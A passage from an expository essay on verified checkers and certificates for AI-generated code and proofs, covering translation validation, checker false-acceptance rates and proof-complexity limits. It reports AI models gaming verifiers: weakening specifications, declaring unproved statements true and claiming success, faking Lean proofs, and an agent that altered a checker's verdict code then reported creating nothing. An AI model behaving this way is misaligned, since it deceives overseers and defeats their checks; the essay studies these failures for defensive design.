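The validator has to return "false" whenever it can't establish that the translation is correct. The compiler then reports an error. If the source and target are in the same language, as they are for most optimizations, the compiler can instead keep the source program unchanged. Leroy proves that, with either choice, an unverified compiler combined with a verified validator is a verified compiler.

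CompCert uses this approach for register allocation, which decides which variables go into the processor's few registers. Two variables can't share a register if the program needs both values at the same time. Finding a good assignment is a difficult graph-coloring problem, so CompCert leaves it to unverified code. A verified checker then confirms that no conflicting variables share a register, which is easy to check.

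Researchers have written verified validators for other optimizations, including instruction scheduling and software pipelining, which overlaps successive passes of a loop. Each handles one kind of change, and Lopes and colleagues note that such validators are simpler and easier to verify than general ones. The approach is worthwhile when the validator is smaller and simpler than the code it checks.

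### A language model that translates C into Rust

Validation should suit language models well, because it doesn't matter how the model arrived at its translation. In *HEIMDALL*, Dasu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models translate small Linux kernel extensions from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Their system compiles each translation, runs the kernel's safety check and applies a set of rules against risky Rust code. It then follows the possible paths through both compiled programs and uses an SMT solver to search for an input on which they behave differently. If any step fails, the model gets the details and tries again.

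With Claude Opus 4.6 as the translator, Heimdall's results for 102 programs were:

| Final result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 96 |
| Proved for some entry points, undecided for others | 3 |
| Undecided | 3 |
| Refuted | 0 |

Retries explain why no program ended up refuted. Dasu and colleagues also let coding agents translate 51 of the programs without Heimdall and decide when the work was finished. Every translation compiled, but only two to six of the 51 passed all the checks, depending on the model. With Heimdall's feedback, 50 of Opus 4.6's translations passed. Part of this gap comes from the rules against risky code, which a translation can break while still behaving like the original.

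The six programs that Heimdall could not fully prove all exceeded its limits on time, memory or the number of paths. A refutation includes an input on which the programs differ, and this helps the model find its mistake, but a timeout gives it much less information. The model also cannot always follow Christiano's advice and submit something easier to check. It can simplify its translation, but the checker also has to analyze the original C program, which the model cannot change.

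By default, "proved equivalent" means Heimdall has shown that the C program and its translation behave the same on runs where every call to a kernel function succeeds, ignoring the contents of the event records they send out. Requiring identical behavior would have made Heimdall reject improvements, because many of the C programs had bugs that a good translation should fix. For a program whose job is to report events, the default comparison leaves out much of what its users care about.

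A stricter mode compares those records, and Dasu and colleagues also ran ten of the translations alongside their originals. The outputs matched in all 1,000 trials, apart from fields that vary between runs and one where the translation fixed a leak. Even so, when a model retries until it passes, nothing requires it to get the ignored parts right.

### Editing children's games without changing them

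In *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs*, Si and Zhang (2026) apply a fail-closed checker to Scratch, a language in which children build games from colored blocks. They argue that an optimizer that silently changes a child's game is worse than no optimizer, because the child probably can't find the change or undo it.

In the CertiBlock system, an untrusted optimizer proposes an edit with a short certificate. The certificate gives the type of edit, its location, the standard for "unchanged" and digital fingerprints of the project before and after. It contains no proof. The checker compares the fingerprints with the actual files, confirms that it supports this type of edit and works out every safety condition itself. It accepts the edit only if it can establish all of them. It rejects the edit in every other case, including when it encounters an unknown block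 or one of the tests crashes.

Suppose a script moves a cat to the center of the screen and then immediately somewhere else. The optimizer may propose deleting the first move because it seems pointless. The checker has to confirm that Scratch draws no frame between the two moves and that nothing else reveals the cat's position, such as a pen drawing a line behind it or another script copying the cat. The second move must also use fixed coordinates within the screen, because Scratch may adjust a move near the edge depending on where the cat was before.

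Si and Zhang tested CertiBlock on 300 randomly chosen public projects, and the checker accepted at least one edit on 283 of them, or 94 percent. Most were simple cleanup:

| Type of edit | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Remove unused or duplicate costumes, sounds and other assets | 267 |
| Remove code that can never run | 56 |
| Remove comments | 25 |
| Remove a visual change that is overwritten before anyone sees it | 17 |
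| Remove a message that no script receives | 6 |
| Remove a variable change that is overwritten before anything reads it | 0 |

The 94 percent figure is the share of projects with at least one edit the checker could approve, not the share of good edits it approved. For overwritten visual changes, a preliminary scan found candidates in 27 projects, and the checker accepted an edit in 17 of them. In the other ten projects, some candidates may have been unsafe and others safe but too hard to confirm.

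Before the final tests, an independent audit found eight false acceptances, although each type of edit had passed its own test suite. Four involved costumes. Scratch numbers a character's costumes, so deleting an unused one lowers the number of every costume after it. The character looked the same, but another script displayed its costume number, so the player saw a change. Si and Zhang fixed all eight errors and added tests for them.

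They then took acceptable edits and added a second, undeclared change to each, such as a different number or an extra block. The hardened checker rejected all 4,278 of these variants. This is good evidence that an optimizer can't get undeclared changes past the checker, but weaker evidence against errors like the costume bug, where the checker misjudged the effects of the declared edit.

Two other tests bear more directly on such errors. Si and Zhang built an optimizer that deleted overwritten visual changes without checking whether the player might see them. On the 300 projects, 18 of its deletions visibly changed the game, and the checker rejected all 18. They also ran the projects in Scratch before and after each accepted edit and found no differences, though six projects behaved too unpredictably to compare. Each run was short and gave empty answers to any questions the game asked, so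 the test could have missed rare differences.

The checker takes less than a tenth of a second per project on average, but it has 9,921 lines of Python, about three times as many as the optimizer. A machine-checked proof covers the main argument about overwritten changes, but not the Python code. People therefore have to trust more code than if they had simply trusted the optimizer. The advantage of Si and Zhang's approach, which differs from CompCert's, is that people can keep improving the optimizer without reviewing it again.

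### What a false rejection costs

If CertiBlock's checker rejected everything, every child would keep the game they already had. When a rejected optimization leaves the original program in use, the only loss from a false rejection is the missed improvement. With other fallbacks, false rejections by the same checker can have far worse consequences.

Suppose a function is worth 100 as it stands and 110 after an optimization. All the proposed optimizations are in fact correct, but the checker confirms only 22 percent of them, as Alive2 did in the five applications. With different fallbacks, the average results would be:

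| After a rejection | Average value | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 102.2 | 7.8 |
| Try up to two more times, then keep the original | 105.3, minus the cost of trying | 4.7, plus the cost of trying |
| Use a weaker optimization worth 105 that the checker always confirms | 106.1 | 3.9 |
| Produce nothing | 24.2 | 85.8 |

The last row is optimistic, because a program usually needs all its functions, and a single rejection could leave the user with no program. A compiler that translates C into machine code faces this problem, since the processor can't run the C source instead. The compiler can avoid the problem by first producing a plain translation that it can confirm, and then treating each optimization as optional.

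The figure for retries assumes that each attempt has an independent 22 percent chance of success. That is reasonable if the producer makes random mistakes, but less so if the checker times out on the same difficult code each time. Heimdall's retries worked well, averaging about 3 dollars and 27 minutes per program. But each retry is also another chance for an unsound checker to accept a flawed output.

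After a rejection, falling back on a weaker method often recovers much of the loss. Touchstone left array-bounds checks in programs that it couldn't prove safe without them, and the Linux kernel's verifier sometimes uses run-time checks in a similar way. But somebody has to build and maintain the fallback method, and if it has its own checker, that checker becomes part of the trusted base.

The choice of fallback also affects how many false rejections people will tolerate. Necula wanted to eliminate virtually all false alarms because a person had to investigate each one. If GCC had instead kept the unoptimized version of a function whenever the validator raised an alarm, a 10 percent false-alarm rate would have left one function in ten without one optimization, and few users would have noticed.

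The fallback therefore does little harm, but it can hide problems. Saltzer and Schroeder expected people who were wrongly refused access to complain. Nobody is likely to complain about a program that works but could have been slightly faster, so developers need to record rejections if they want to find bugs in the compiler or weaknesses in the validator.

Keeping the original is also a poor fallback if the original is harmful. Ten of the C programs in the Heimdall study leaked data from the kernel's memory, and one leaked enough to defeat a protection that hides the location of the kernel's code. For all ten, Heimdall proved translations that close the leaks. If its checker had timed out on one of them, the leaking program would have stayed in use until somebody fixed it another way.

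## When the checker or the specification is wrong

Treating "unknown" as a rejection does not protect against a checker that wrongly returns "yes". If a bug makes the company's checker accept some unsafe programs, a customer who keeps the fastest accepted variant may end up with an unsafe one without learning of the bug.

### How repeated attempts find a rare error

The earlier calculation for a reviewer who passes one flawed program in a thousand applies to any checker whose errors are independent. If p is the chance of a false acceptance on each flawed attempt, at least one of n attempts passes with probability

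1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−pn).

For a checker that wrongly confirms one flawed output in 10,000, this gives:

| Flawed attempts | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

To keep the chance below 1 percent over 100,000 attempts, the company would need a checker that accepts no more than about one in ten million flawed outputs. A trained model used as the judge is unlikely to be nearly that reliable.

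In practice, a checker's errors are rarely independent. Resubmitting the same program usually gets the same verdict, so repetition doesn't help the producer. But once the producer finds a trick that fools the checker, it can build other programs around that trick, and training rewards it for this. Its chance of success per attempt may then be far higher than 1 in 10,000.

A low error rate is also less reassuring when the task is hard. Suppose only one attempt in 100,000 is correct, and the checker accepts it but also wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of the others. About ten incorrect attempts will pass, so roughly 10 of every 11 accepted outputs will be flawed.

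Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured something similar. They had language models write proofs for 659 university competition problems in Lean, a proof assistant whose small kernel checks proofs step by step. A known bug in the software around the kernel could hide the warning that a proof has a missing step. To catch such proofs, they had Lean list the axioms that each accepted proof relied on. Of the three models they tested, only DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had false proofs accepted:

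| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems apparently solved | Actually solved | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Separate attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

The tree search breaks a problem into steps and spends more attempts on the promising ones. Going from 32 to 128 separate attempts per problem added five apparent solutions but only one real one. False solutions doubled while attempts quadrupled, which suggests that the bug was much easier to trigger on some problems than on others. These counts are small and come from single runs, and Bodla and Yang don't attribute the tree search's larger number of false proofs to the method itself.

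A sound checker never accepts an output that violates the specification, so optimization pressure favors outputs that meet the specification but lack something the recipient wanted. It also favors outputs that exploit errors in parts of the trusted base that the soundness proof doesn't cover, such as the code that reads the input.

### Making the statement easier to prove

A verifier can only confirm the statement it receives, so a producer that can alter the statement may pass without improving the program. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model rewarded for passing a verifier can cheat by changing the specification or by assuming what it was supposed to prove.

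One of their examples is a program that looks for a number x in a list. It should return the position of the first x, or the length of the list if there is none. The specification has three conditions:

- The result lies between 0 and the length of the list.
- If the result is less than the length, the entry at that position is x.
- No earlier entry is x.

If a model deleted the last condition, it could submit a program that always returns the length. The program would never find anything, but the verifier would correctly confirm that it meets the remaining two conditions.

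Assuming the conclusion is even easier, because many verifiers let programmers declare a statement true without proving it, which is useful while a proof is unfinished. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), coding agents wrote security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. When an agent couldn't prove some statements about an encryption component, it declared them true and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and the agents' instructions now forbid this. The agents then began excluding code from verification in many places. Philipp couldn't ban exclusions outright because some are legitimate, such as those for code that handles network connections.

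In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), Meituan's LongCat team reports finding nine kinds of fake proof in the output of a Lean prover that had learned to cheat. The tricks include replacing the theorem with a trivial one of the same name, making Lean stop reading before it reaches the theorem, adding a false axiom, and redefining a concept that the theorem uses. The team's remedy is a program that compares the structure of the submitted file with that of the original problem.

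*RAIN* (2026) describes an agent that writes proofs for the proof assistant Rocq. The system records the theorem statement before the agent starts and rejects the result if the statement has changed, even if Rocq accepts the altered project. It also disregards the agent's claim to have succeeded.

Ma and colleagues detect cheating and also penalize it during training. A fully verified program with the original specification scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial attempt scores between 0 and 1. A program that passes only because the model changed the specification scores below 0. One that assumes what it should have proved scores −2 or less, which is worse than the −1.5 for submitting nothing. These penalties should discourage cheating that the audit can recognize, but a model would still gain from a trick that the audit misses.

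Comparing specifications doesn't work when the model's task is to write one. A specification that guarantees nothing is easy to verify, so it can score higher than a meaningful one that fails. *SpecRL* (2026), a method for training models to write specifications, addresses this by giving no reward to those it recognizes as trivial. *TLA-Prover* (2026), which trains a model to describe systems whose parts run at the same time, uses mutation testing for the same purpose, deliberately introducing small errors to see whether the check now fails. A condition that is true of every system will still pass, which shows it is useless.

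### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A model can also exploit a specification without changing it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that a model in training often met the specification by calling a function that was already in the file and supplied the answer. The verifier correctly accepted these programs. The people who prepared the tasks had wanted the model to write the logic itself, but the specification didn't require that.

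Honest mistakes get through in the same way. The verifier in Philipp's SPARK project proved 49,280 statements about the code, yet the code contained errors. One program, which implemented the secure remote login protocol SSH, combined several values to make an encryption key but put two of them in the wrong order. No statement covered the order, so every proof succeeded. The opening exchange with another computer also seemed to work. The error showed only when the first encrypted packet came out wrong in a test against OpenSSH, a widely used implementation.

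An encoding routine in another component was correct for the smallest version of an encryption scheme but wrong for larger ones. Standard test data for the larger versions exposed the error. For most components, the verifier had proved only that there were no run-time errors such as overflows, so a program could pass and still compute the wrong result. Even a program proved to compute the right result could leak a secret key through the time it takes to run, so Philipp's agents had to pass separate timing tests.

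Mathematical benchmarks have similar gaps. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automated checks on about 10,000 Lean problems from 13 versions of five benchmarks. The checks found 398 defects that a machine could confirm, such as statements with a counterexample or with assumptions that contradict each other. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so a model can "solve" such a problem without doing the intended mathematics. The versions overlap, so 398 out of 10,000 isn't an error rate for distinct problems.

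Some of these defects are hard to notice. In Lean, 2 - 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a formula that looks right on paper may mean something else. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that defects could raise or lower a model's score, because some make a problem trivial and others make it impossible.

### Where verified software goes wrong

Tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler, give the clearest evidence that a soundness proof removes errors from the code it covers. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, reports that the test generator Csmith found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, but none in the verified parts of CompCert. Csmith tested all three compilers, so CompCert's result isn't just due to a lack of testing.

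*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) traces bugs in CompCert to the specification and to the unverified code that people have to trust. Most were in the compiler's last stage, which expands and prints the machine instructions. They were ordinary programming mistakes that systematic testing can find.

Proof checkers benefit from verification too. *Keel* (2026) reports that 64 million altered certificates exposed several bugs in an unverified checker for the Linux kernel, while its verified counterpart never crashed or hung.

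### A project that assumes its agents will cheat

Philipp designed his November 2026 project on the assumption that AI agents may be wrong or may game their objective. Agents, nearly all of them running Claude Opus 5.5, write all the code, specifications and proofs. A person decides what to build and reviews the specifications, but nobody reviews the code or proofs. The project has to withstand an agent that weakens a specification, hides an assumption, edits a test, exploits a bug in a checker or falsely reports success.

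When a solver reports that a formula has no solution, the project accepts the answer only if a verified checker accepts the solver's certificate. For most kinds of certificate, the agents built two such checkers. They generated one from definitions in Isabelle and wrote a faster one in Rust, which they verified with a tool called Verus.

This design was circular at first. Verus translates a program into logical formulas and relies on the solver z3 to check them, so a bug in z3 could have led Verus to approve a faulty checker. The agents therefore modified z3 to produce certificates and ran their checkers on every z3 answer that Verus had used. They also validated the last step of the translation from programs into formulas, because an error there could have led z3 to give a correct result for the wrong formula.

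All 3,726 of z3's answers passed both tests. They came from the three fast checkers themselves and 17 small examples, 20 Rust packages in all. Two checkers accepted 3,710 of them. The other 16 involved arithmetic on fixed-length strings of bits, for which the project has only one checker. The agents had designed the certificates around this code, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the method would work on other people's programs.

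In answer-set programming, a solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy a list of rules. The agents ran one such solver, clingo, 16,015 times. Both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 runs. Another 322 runs used settings for which clingo couldn't produce proofs, and the remaining 31 yielded no valid proof.

The original verification with Verus took 1,405 seconds. Checking the 3,726 answers took another 1,345 seconds, so certification roughly doubled the total time. The ratio varied widely; for the answer-set checker, verification took 75 seconds and certification took 545.

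### Errors in existing solvers and checkers

The agents' tests found errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One checker accepted a final step that had no justification, and another misread numbers written in an unusual way. In its normal configuration, z3 wrongly reported that some satisfiable formulas about finite sets had no solution. The solver inside clingo sometimes reported a solution as the best when a better one existed. Philipp reported most of the defects on November 18, and within three days the developers of z3 and clingo's solver had fixed several.

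A new solver called Sundance ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so it could report a contradiction that involved a withdrawn assumption. Philipp's checker accepted the resulting proof, and even a verified checker would have done so, because the proof was valid, but for a different problem. To prevent this, the checker has to read the original problem itself, just as the recipient of proof-carrying code computes the verification condition from the program it receives.

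### Reviews that contradicted the validator

Validating the translation step required a mathematical definition of what Verus's internal language means. That definition failed four of six reviews by separate agents, even though the agents' own validator had reported complete success every time.

The reviewers found that the definition allowed false axioms and treated some names as the same when they should have been distinct. In the fourth round, a reviewer built a complete exploit in which two trusted programs read the same specially written symbol differently, so the project certified a false result. The agents made both programs follow the same reading rules, then compared them on two million altered or random inputs and found no other disagreement.

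The checkers had a similar problem, because verification covered how they reached a verdict but not how they reported it. As a test, the agents swapped the code that runs after a proof is accepted with the code that runs after one is rejected, so that the checker printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. Verus still approved the altered program. The agents then extended the proof to cover which code runs after each verdict, but the code that prints the words is still trusted without proof.

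### Planted defects

Philipp also wanted to know whether the project would stop a deliberate attack. Agents with instructions to devise their own attacks mostly refused or stopped because of their safety guardrails. One had already altered the code that prints the verdict, and then reported that it had created nothing. Philipp's team switched to a fixed list of planted defects:

| Type of attack | Planted | Initially undetected | Undetected after fixes |
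|---|---|---|---|
| False proof that a formula has no solution | 5 | 0 | – |
| Error in the translation into formulas | 39 | 0 | – |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden assumption or other way to skip a proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that can never fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The verified checkers and the translation validator stopped all 44 attacks on them, but the tools that enforced the project's rules missed 14 of 17. One tool prevented agents from changing a frozen specification in an editor, but they could still change it with ordinary system commands. Another searched for hidden assumptions one line at a time, so it missed one that spanned two lines.

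The last column comes from rerunning the attacks that the fixes were meant to stop, so it doesn't show how the tools would handle new ones. An outside reviewer came up with two variations of the verdict-printing attack that got past an early fix. The list also contains only attacks that somebody thought of, and an agent under strong optimization pressure might find others.

Some backdoors would get past every automatic check. The specification for the SAT checker requires that it never accept a false proof, but doesn't forbid it from secretly copying its input somewhere else, so a checker that did this would still meet the specification. Philipp didn't build such a checker, but concludes that only a review of the specification could catch the backdoor.

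### How much the remedies help

Freezing a specification stops a producer from weakening it, if the producer can't get around the lock. Philipp's locks run under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. A lock that the agents have no permission to change would be safer. Even a perfect lock would preserve any mistake already in the specification, such as a missing condition about the order of values in an SSH key.

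The value of a second checker depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If each checker accepts one flawed output in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will accept one in 100 million. A producer that submits 100,000 flawed outputs would then have about a 0.1 percent chance of having both checkers accept at least one. But if a tenth of the outputs that fool one checker also fool the other, both will accept one in 100,000, and the producer's chance rises to 63 percent.

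The soundness proofs of Philipp's two checkers rest on different tools, which limits the errors the checkers can share. This is useful because Philipp knows of three bugs in Verus that let it accept false statements. Certifying z3's answers wouldn't reveal these bugs, since in these cases z3 correctly answers a formula that Verus should never have produced. The checkers generated from Isabelle don't depend on Verus, so a flawed certificate would have to pass them as well.

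The specifications have less protection. Agents from the same family of models wrote them, translated them for the second checker and did many of the reviews, so they could all misunderstand something in the same way. Philipp suggests using a different family for one member of each pair.

Each part of the project also comes with a list of everything that remains trusted, and a tool compares the list of skipped proofs with the code. This shows people where to look, though it doesn't make the trusted parts correct. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and verified Rust, but a person has to review only about 5,000 lines of specifications. Nearly 10,000 more lines, mostly for reading input, are trusted although no person has reviewed them. The project relies on tests and, in most cases, a second implementation to catch errors there. When a reviewer planted 18 errors in one input reader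 that had no second implementation, the agents' original tests missed 15, including three that could have led to false acceptances.

### What remains of Wentworth's objection

Wentworth objected that an adversary could search for something that the judge would wrongly accept. Verified checkers largely remove this risk for the steps of a proof, and none of the false proofs in Philipp's tests passed.

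The specification can still be wrong. A person has to decide whether a formal statement captures what they want, and no checker can prove that it does. If the reviewer is wrongly sure that it does, they have no "unknown" to reject. A producer that searches widely will tend to find outputs that the specification should have ruled out but didn't, even if it never tampers with the specification.

Reviewers in Philipp's project found errors by producing specific counterexamples that others could confirm, which gives some support to Christiano's reliance on critics. But a review that finds no errors can't prove that none remain.

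This problem is more serious when what people want is harder to state. The Isabelle specification for checking that a formula has no solution is 26 lines long, so a logician can compare it with the textbook definition. A full specification of the SSH program would have to restate much of the protocol's standard. A reviewer who misread the standard in the same way as the agent would approve both the specification and the wrongly ordered key.

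## What a certificate requirement rules out in principle

Even with a sound checker and the right specification, a fail-closed rule rejects some good outputs because they have no certificate that the checker can verify in time. How much the recipient loses depends on the request. "Is this program safe?" is about a given object, while "Write a safe program that sorts my messages" lets the producer choose among many acceptable programs. The hospital with software already in its patients' pacemakers has a given-object task, and the company with the server has a free-choice task.

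Most theorems about the limits of verification concern objects we are given, though people often quote them as if they applied equally to objects we are free to choose. Lance Fortnow points out in the blog post *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that people knew how most well-designed programs worked, despite Rice's theorem.

### Short proofs and given objects

In *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (1979), Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow asked how short proofs of tautologies can be if any style of proof is allowed. A tautology is a formula that is true under every assignment of truth values to its variables. A formula has no satisfying assignment exactly when its negation is a tautology, so they were in effect asking how short a proof can be when a SAT solver answers "unsatisfiable".

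In their definition, a proof system is a fast procedure f that turns strings of symbols into tautologies and can produce every tautology from some string. If f(w) = A, then w is a proof of A. The definition covers truth tables, clausal proofs and textbook logic, as well as systems that nobody has thought of yet. A system has short proofs if there is a polynomial p such that

every tautology A has a proof w with |w| ≤ p(|A|).

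Cook and Reckhow proved that a proof system with short proofs of all tautologies exists if and only if NP = coNP. "Is A a tautology?" is a coNP question, and every other coNP question translates quickly into one of this form. If such a system exists, its proofs are certificates for "yes", so the tautology question is in NP, and so is the rest of coNP. Swapping "yes" and "no" then shows that all of NP is in coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, tautologies have short certificates by the definition of NP, and those certificates serve as the proofs.

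If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists expect, then however the checker and certificates are designed, any polynomial limit on proof length will leave infinitely many tautologies without a proof short enough to meet it.

The same limit applies to the company's server. For any formula, a customer can write a program that reads a message as a list of truth values, evaluates the formula, and writes outside its block if the result is true. The program is safe exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment, so a certificate of safety also proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. If NP ≠ coNP, some of these safe programs therefore have no short certificate, and a fail-closed checker with a polynomial time limit will reject them whatever the customer sends.

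However, a customer who only cares what the program does can delete the bad write. Since the write never happens, deleting it doesn't change the program's behavior, and the program's safety becomes obvious. A customer who doesn't know whether the write can happen can put a test in front of it instead. The theorem shows that some safe programs have no short certificate, but the customer doesn't need those particular programs.

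Some free-choice tasks include an object that the producer cannot choose. A SAT solver may choose its proof but not the formula. A model that translates C into Rust may choose how to write the Rust, but the result has to match a C program that somebody else wrote. The theorem can affect these tasks directly.

Requiring a certificate never makes a question harder to answer than it would be from scratch. A commenter in Wentworth and Christiano's exchange pointed out that if people may use any proof system, the checker can accept an empty proof and solve the problem itself. In that case, the recipient saves no work.

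### Whether the question is still open

NP versus coNP was still open in early December 2026, despite the many famous problems AI systems had solved that year. A proof that NP ≠ coNP would also settle the better-known question of whether P equals NP, where P is the class of questions that a fast procedure can answer without a certificate. Swapping "yes" and "no" doesn't make a question in P any harder, so if P equaled NP, NP would equal coNP. On December 3, Fortnow described P versus NP as unsolved in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

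P versus NP being open does not show that NP = coNP is unproven, because a proof of NP = coNP would not settle P versus NP. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), a web page about open problems dated December 5, still lists the lengths of proofs in strong proof systems, and their connection to NP versus coNP, as open.

The page also lists proof systems in which researchers have shown that some tautologies need exponentially long proofs. One is resolution, the basic step of clausal proofs. Nobody has even shown that any tautologies need proofs of more than polynomial length in Frege systems, which use the rules of textbook logic, or in extended Frege systems, which can also introduce short names for long formulas.

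DRAT, the standard proof format for SAT solvers, allows a proof to introduce new variables, which makes it as strong as extended Frege up to a polynomial change in proof length. Nobody has proved a superpolynomial lower bound for extended Frege, so nobody can show that any family of formulas requires superpolynomially long DRAT proofs. The known obstacle to certifying symmetry breaking in DRAT was that developers could not find a good way to write the proofs.

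Experts disagree about how long P versus NP will stay open. Fortnow doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". On November 24, after AI models had proved an algebraic analogue, Aaronson put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96 percent (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The next day he said a proof is "not far" (quoted in Basu and Sabin, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, 2026). A proof that P ≠ NP would not necessarily settle whether NP equals coNP.

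*A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) gives a procedure that counts the satisfying assignments of a formula with up to three letters in each clause. It runs in 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ time, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than the number of letters, n. A count of zero confirms that the formula has no satisfying assignment, so the worst case for confirming a negative answer is better than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption, had allowed. This bound is still worse than polynomial, so the result doesn't show that NP = coNP.

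It won't help any real checker either. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that OpenAI's algorithm for the same problem does better than trying every assignment only when the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ letters or clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

A producer may also be unable to find a short proof that exists. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow notes that if P = NP, people could in theory efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof isn't too long. If P ≠ NP, some producers will have good outputs whose short certificates they can't find, and the recipient will lose those outputs too.

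### Properties that a program can test as it runs

In a free-choice task, counting lost functions makes more sense than counting lost programs. Two programs compute the same function if they return the same output for every input, and a recipient usually doesn't mind which one they get. A rule that rejects a million safe programs may do little harm if each has a certifiable replacement.

For many properties, there is a general way to build the replacement. Suppose a quick test P(x, y) decides whether y is an acceptable output for input x, and there is a default output d(x) that always passes. Take any program F, and put it inside a wrapper G:

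G(x) = F(x) if P(x, F(x)) is true, and d(x) otherwise.

G has the property for every input. The proof depends only on the wrapper's two branches, so the same short proof works whatever F is. If F also has the property for every input, the test always passes, and G computes the same function as F. The certificate requirement therefore rules out no function that has the property, even if the reason F has it is too subtle for anyone to prove. F has to return something, but the wrapper can stop it after a fixed time and use the default.

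Version A of the customer's program is roughly version B with such a wrapper around each write, so it loses only the time the tests take.

The certificate doesn't cover how often the wrapper uses the default. Suppose a route planner may return either a route that avoids every closed road or the default message "no route found". A planner that always returns the message meets this specification, and anyone can certify it. The recipient can measure a planner's usefulness by trying it, which is much easier than establishing that it is safe on every input.

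Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor that watches a program run and stops it before it does something forbidden can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a policy that each run obeys or breaks on its own, and every violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be undone.

| Requirement | Can a run-time monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
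| Never write outside the block | Yes | The monitor can test each write beforehand |
| Never send a message after reading a secret file | Yes | The monitor can remember whether the program has read the file |
| Answer every request within a second | Yes, if it can send a default answer | The monitor can answer when the time runs out |
| Answer every request eventually | No | An answer that hasn't come yet may still come |
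| Reveal nothing about a password | No | A leak may show up only when someone compares runs with different passwords |

Schneider's monitors can only stop a program, so they cannot send a default answer. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones can enforce more policies.

A producer who is free to rewrite the program can sometimes do better than any monitor. For example, the producer can run the program with a made-up password to ensure that its public output reveals nothing about the real one. The program never sees the real password, so it cannot leak it, and the output stays the same if it never depended on the password. *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) develops this idea into a general method. The proof that nothing leaks again works for every program,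 if we ignore leaks through running time.

Some tasks have no quick default. If a program has to return the largest prime factor of a number, and "don't know" isn't acceptable, the wrapper needs a slow method that people already trust. That method may take so long that a user would rather have no answer.

For problems whose solutions are easy to test, Leonid Levin found a surprising way around this in 1973. His search program runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter ones a larger share of the time, and tests everything they output. It returns the first solution that passes. If some program finds a solution to x in time t(x), including the test, Levin's search takes at most about

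c · t(x),

where c depends on that program but not on x. The search is easy to prove correct, and it is within a constant factor of the fastest program even if nobody knows which program that is. But c is about 2 to the power of the program's length in bits, which for a program of just 1,000 bits is more than 10³⁰⁰. Like the universality theorem for certifying algorithms, the result shows only that a certifiable program exists, not that anyone would want to use it.

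### Programs that stop on every input

A wrapper can't test whether a program will ever stop, because a program that runs forever may look just like one that needs another second. If the specification is "stops on every input", with no time limit, a certificate requirement rules out some functions entirely, because no program that computes them can be certified.

Suppose a sound checker confirms proofs that a program returns a whole number for every whole number n. Go through all pairs of programs and certificates in order of length, run the checker on each pair, and list the programs it accepts as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. A computer can make this list, because the checker always reaches a verdict within its time limit. Now define

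g(n) = Pₙ(n) + 1.

If the list began with four simple programs, g would start like this:

| Function | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁, always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P₂, doubles n | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| P₃, squares n | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| P₄, always 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| g | 1 | 5 | 10 | 8 |

The numbers on the table's diagonal are 0, 4, 9 and 7, and adding one to each gives the values of g. Every Pₙ stops, so g has a value for every n, and a program can compute it by listing the programs up to Pₙ, running Pₙ on n and adding one. But no certified program computes g. If P₁₀₀₀ did, for example, its output for 1,000 would have to be one more than itself.

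The checker is sound, so every program on the list stops, and therefore the program for g always stops too. But the checker won't accept any proof of this. The company could add "the old checker is sound" to the rules that proofs may use, and g would then get a certificate. But the new checker would have its own, longer list of programs, and its own version of g that no program on that list computes. However many times the company repeated this, it would never certify every function.

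Other examples were not built to defeat a checker. Goodstein's process starts by writing a number in base 2, with the exponents also in base 2, so 4 becomes 2². Each step replaces the base with the next whole number and subtracts 1. Starting from 4, the first step gives 3³ − 1 = 26, which is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, and the second gives 2·4² + 2·4 + 2 − 1 = 41.

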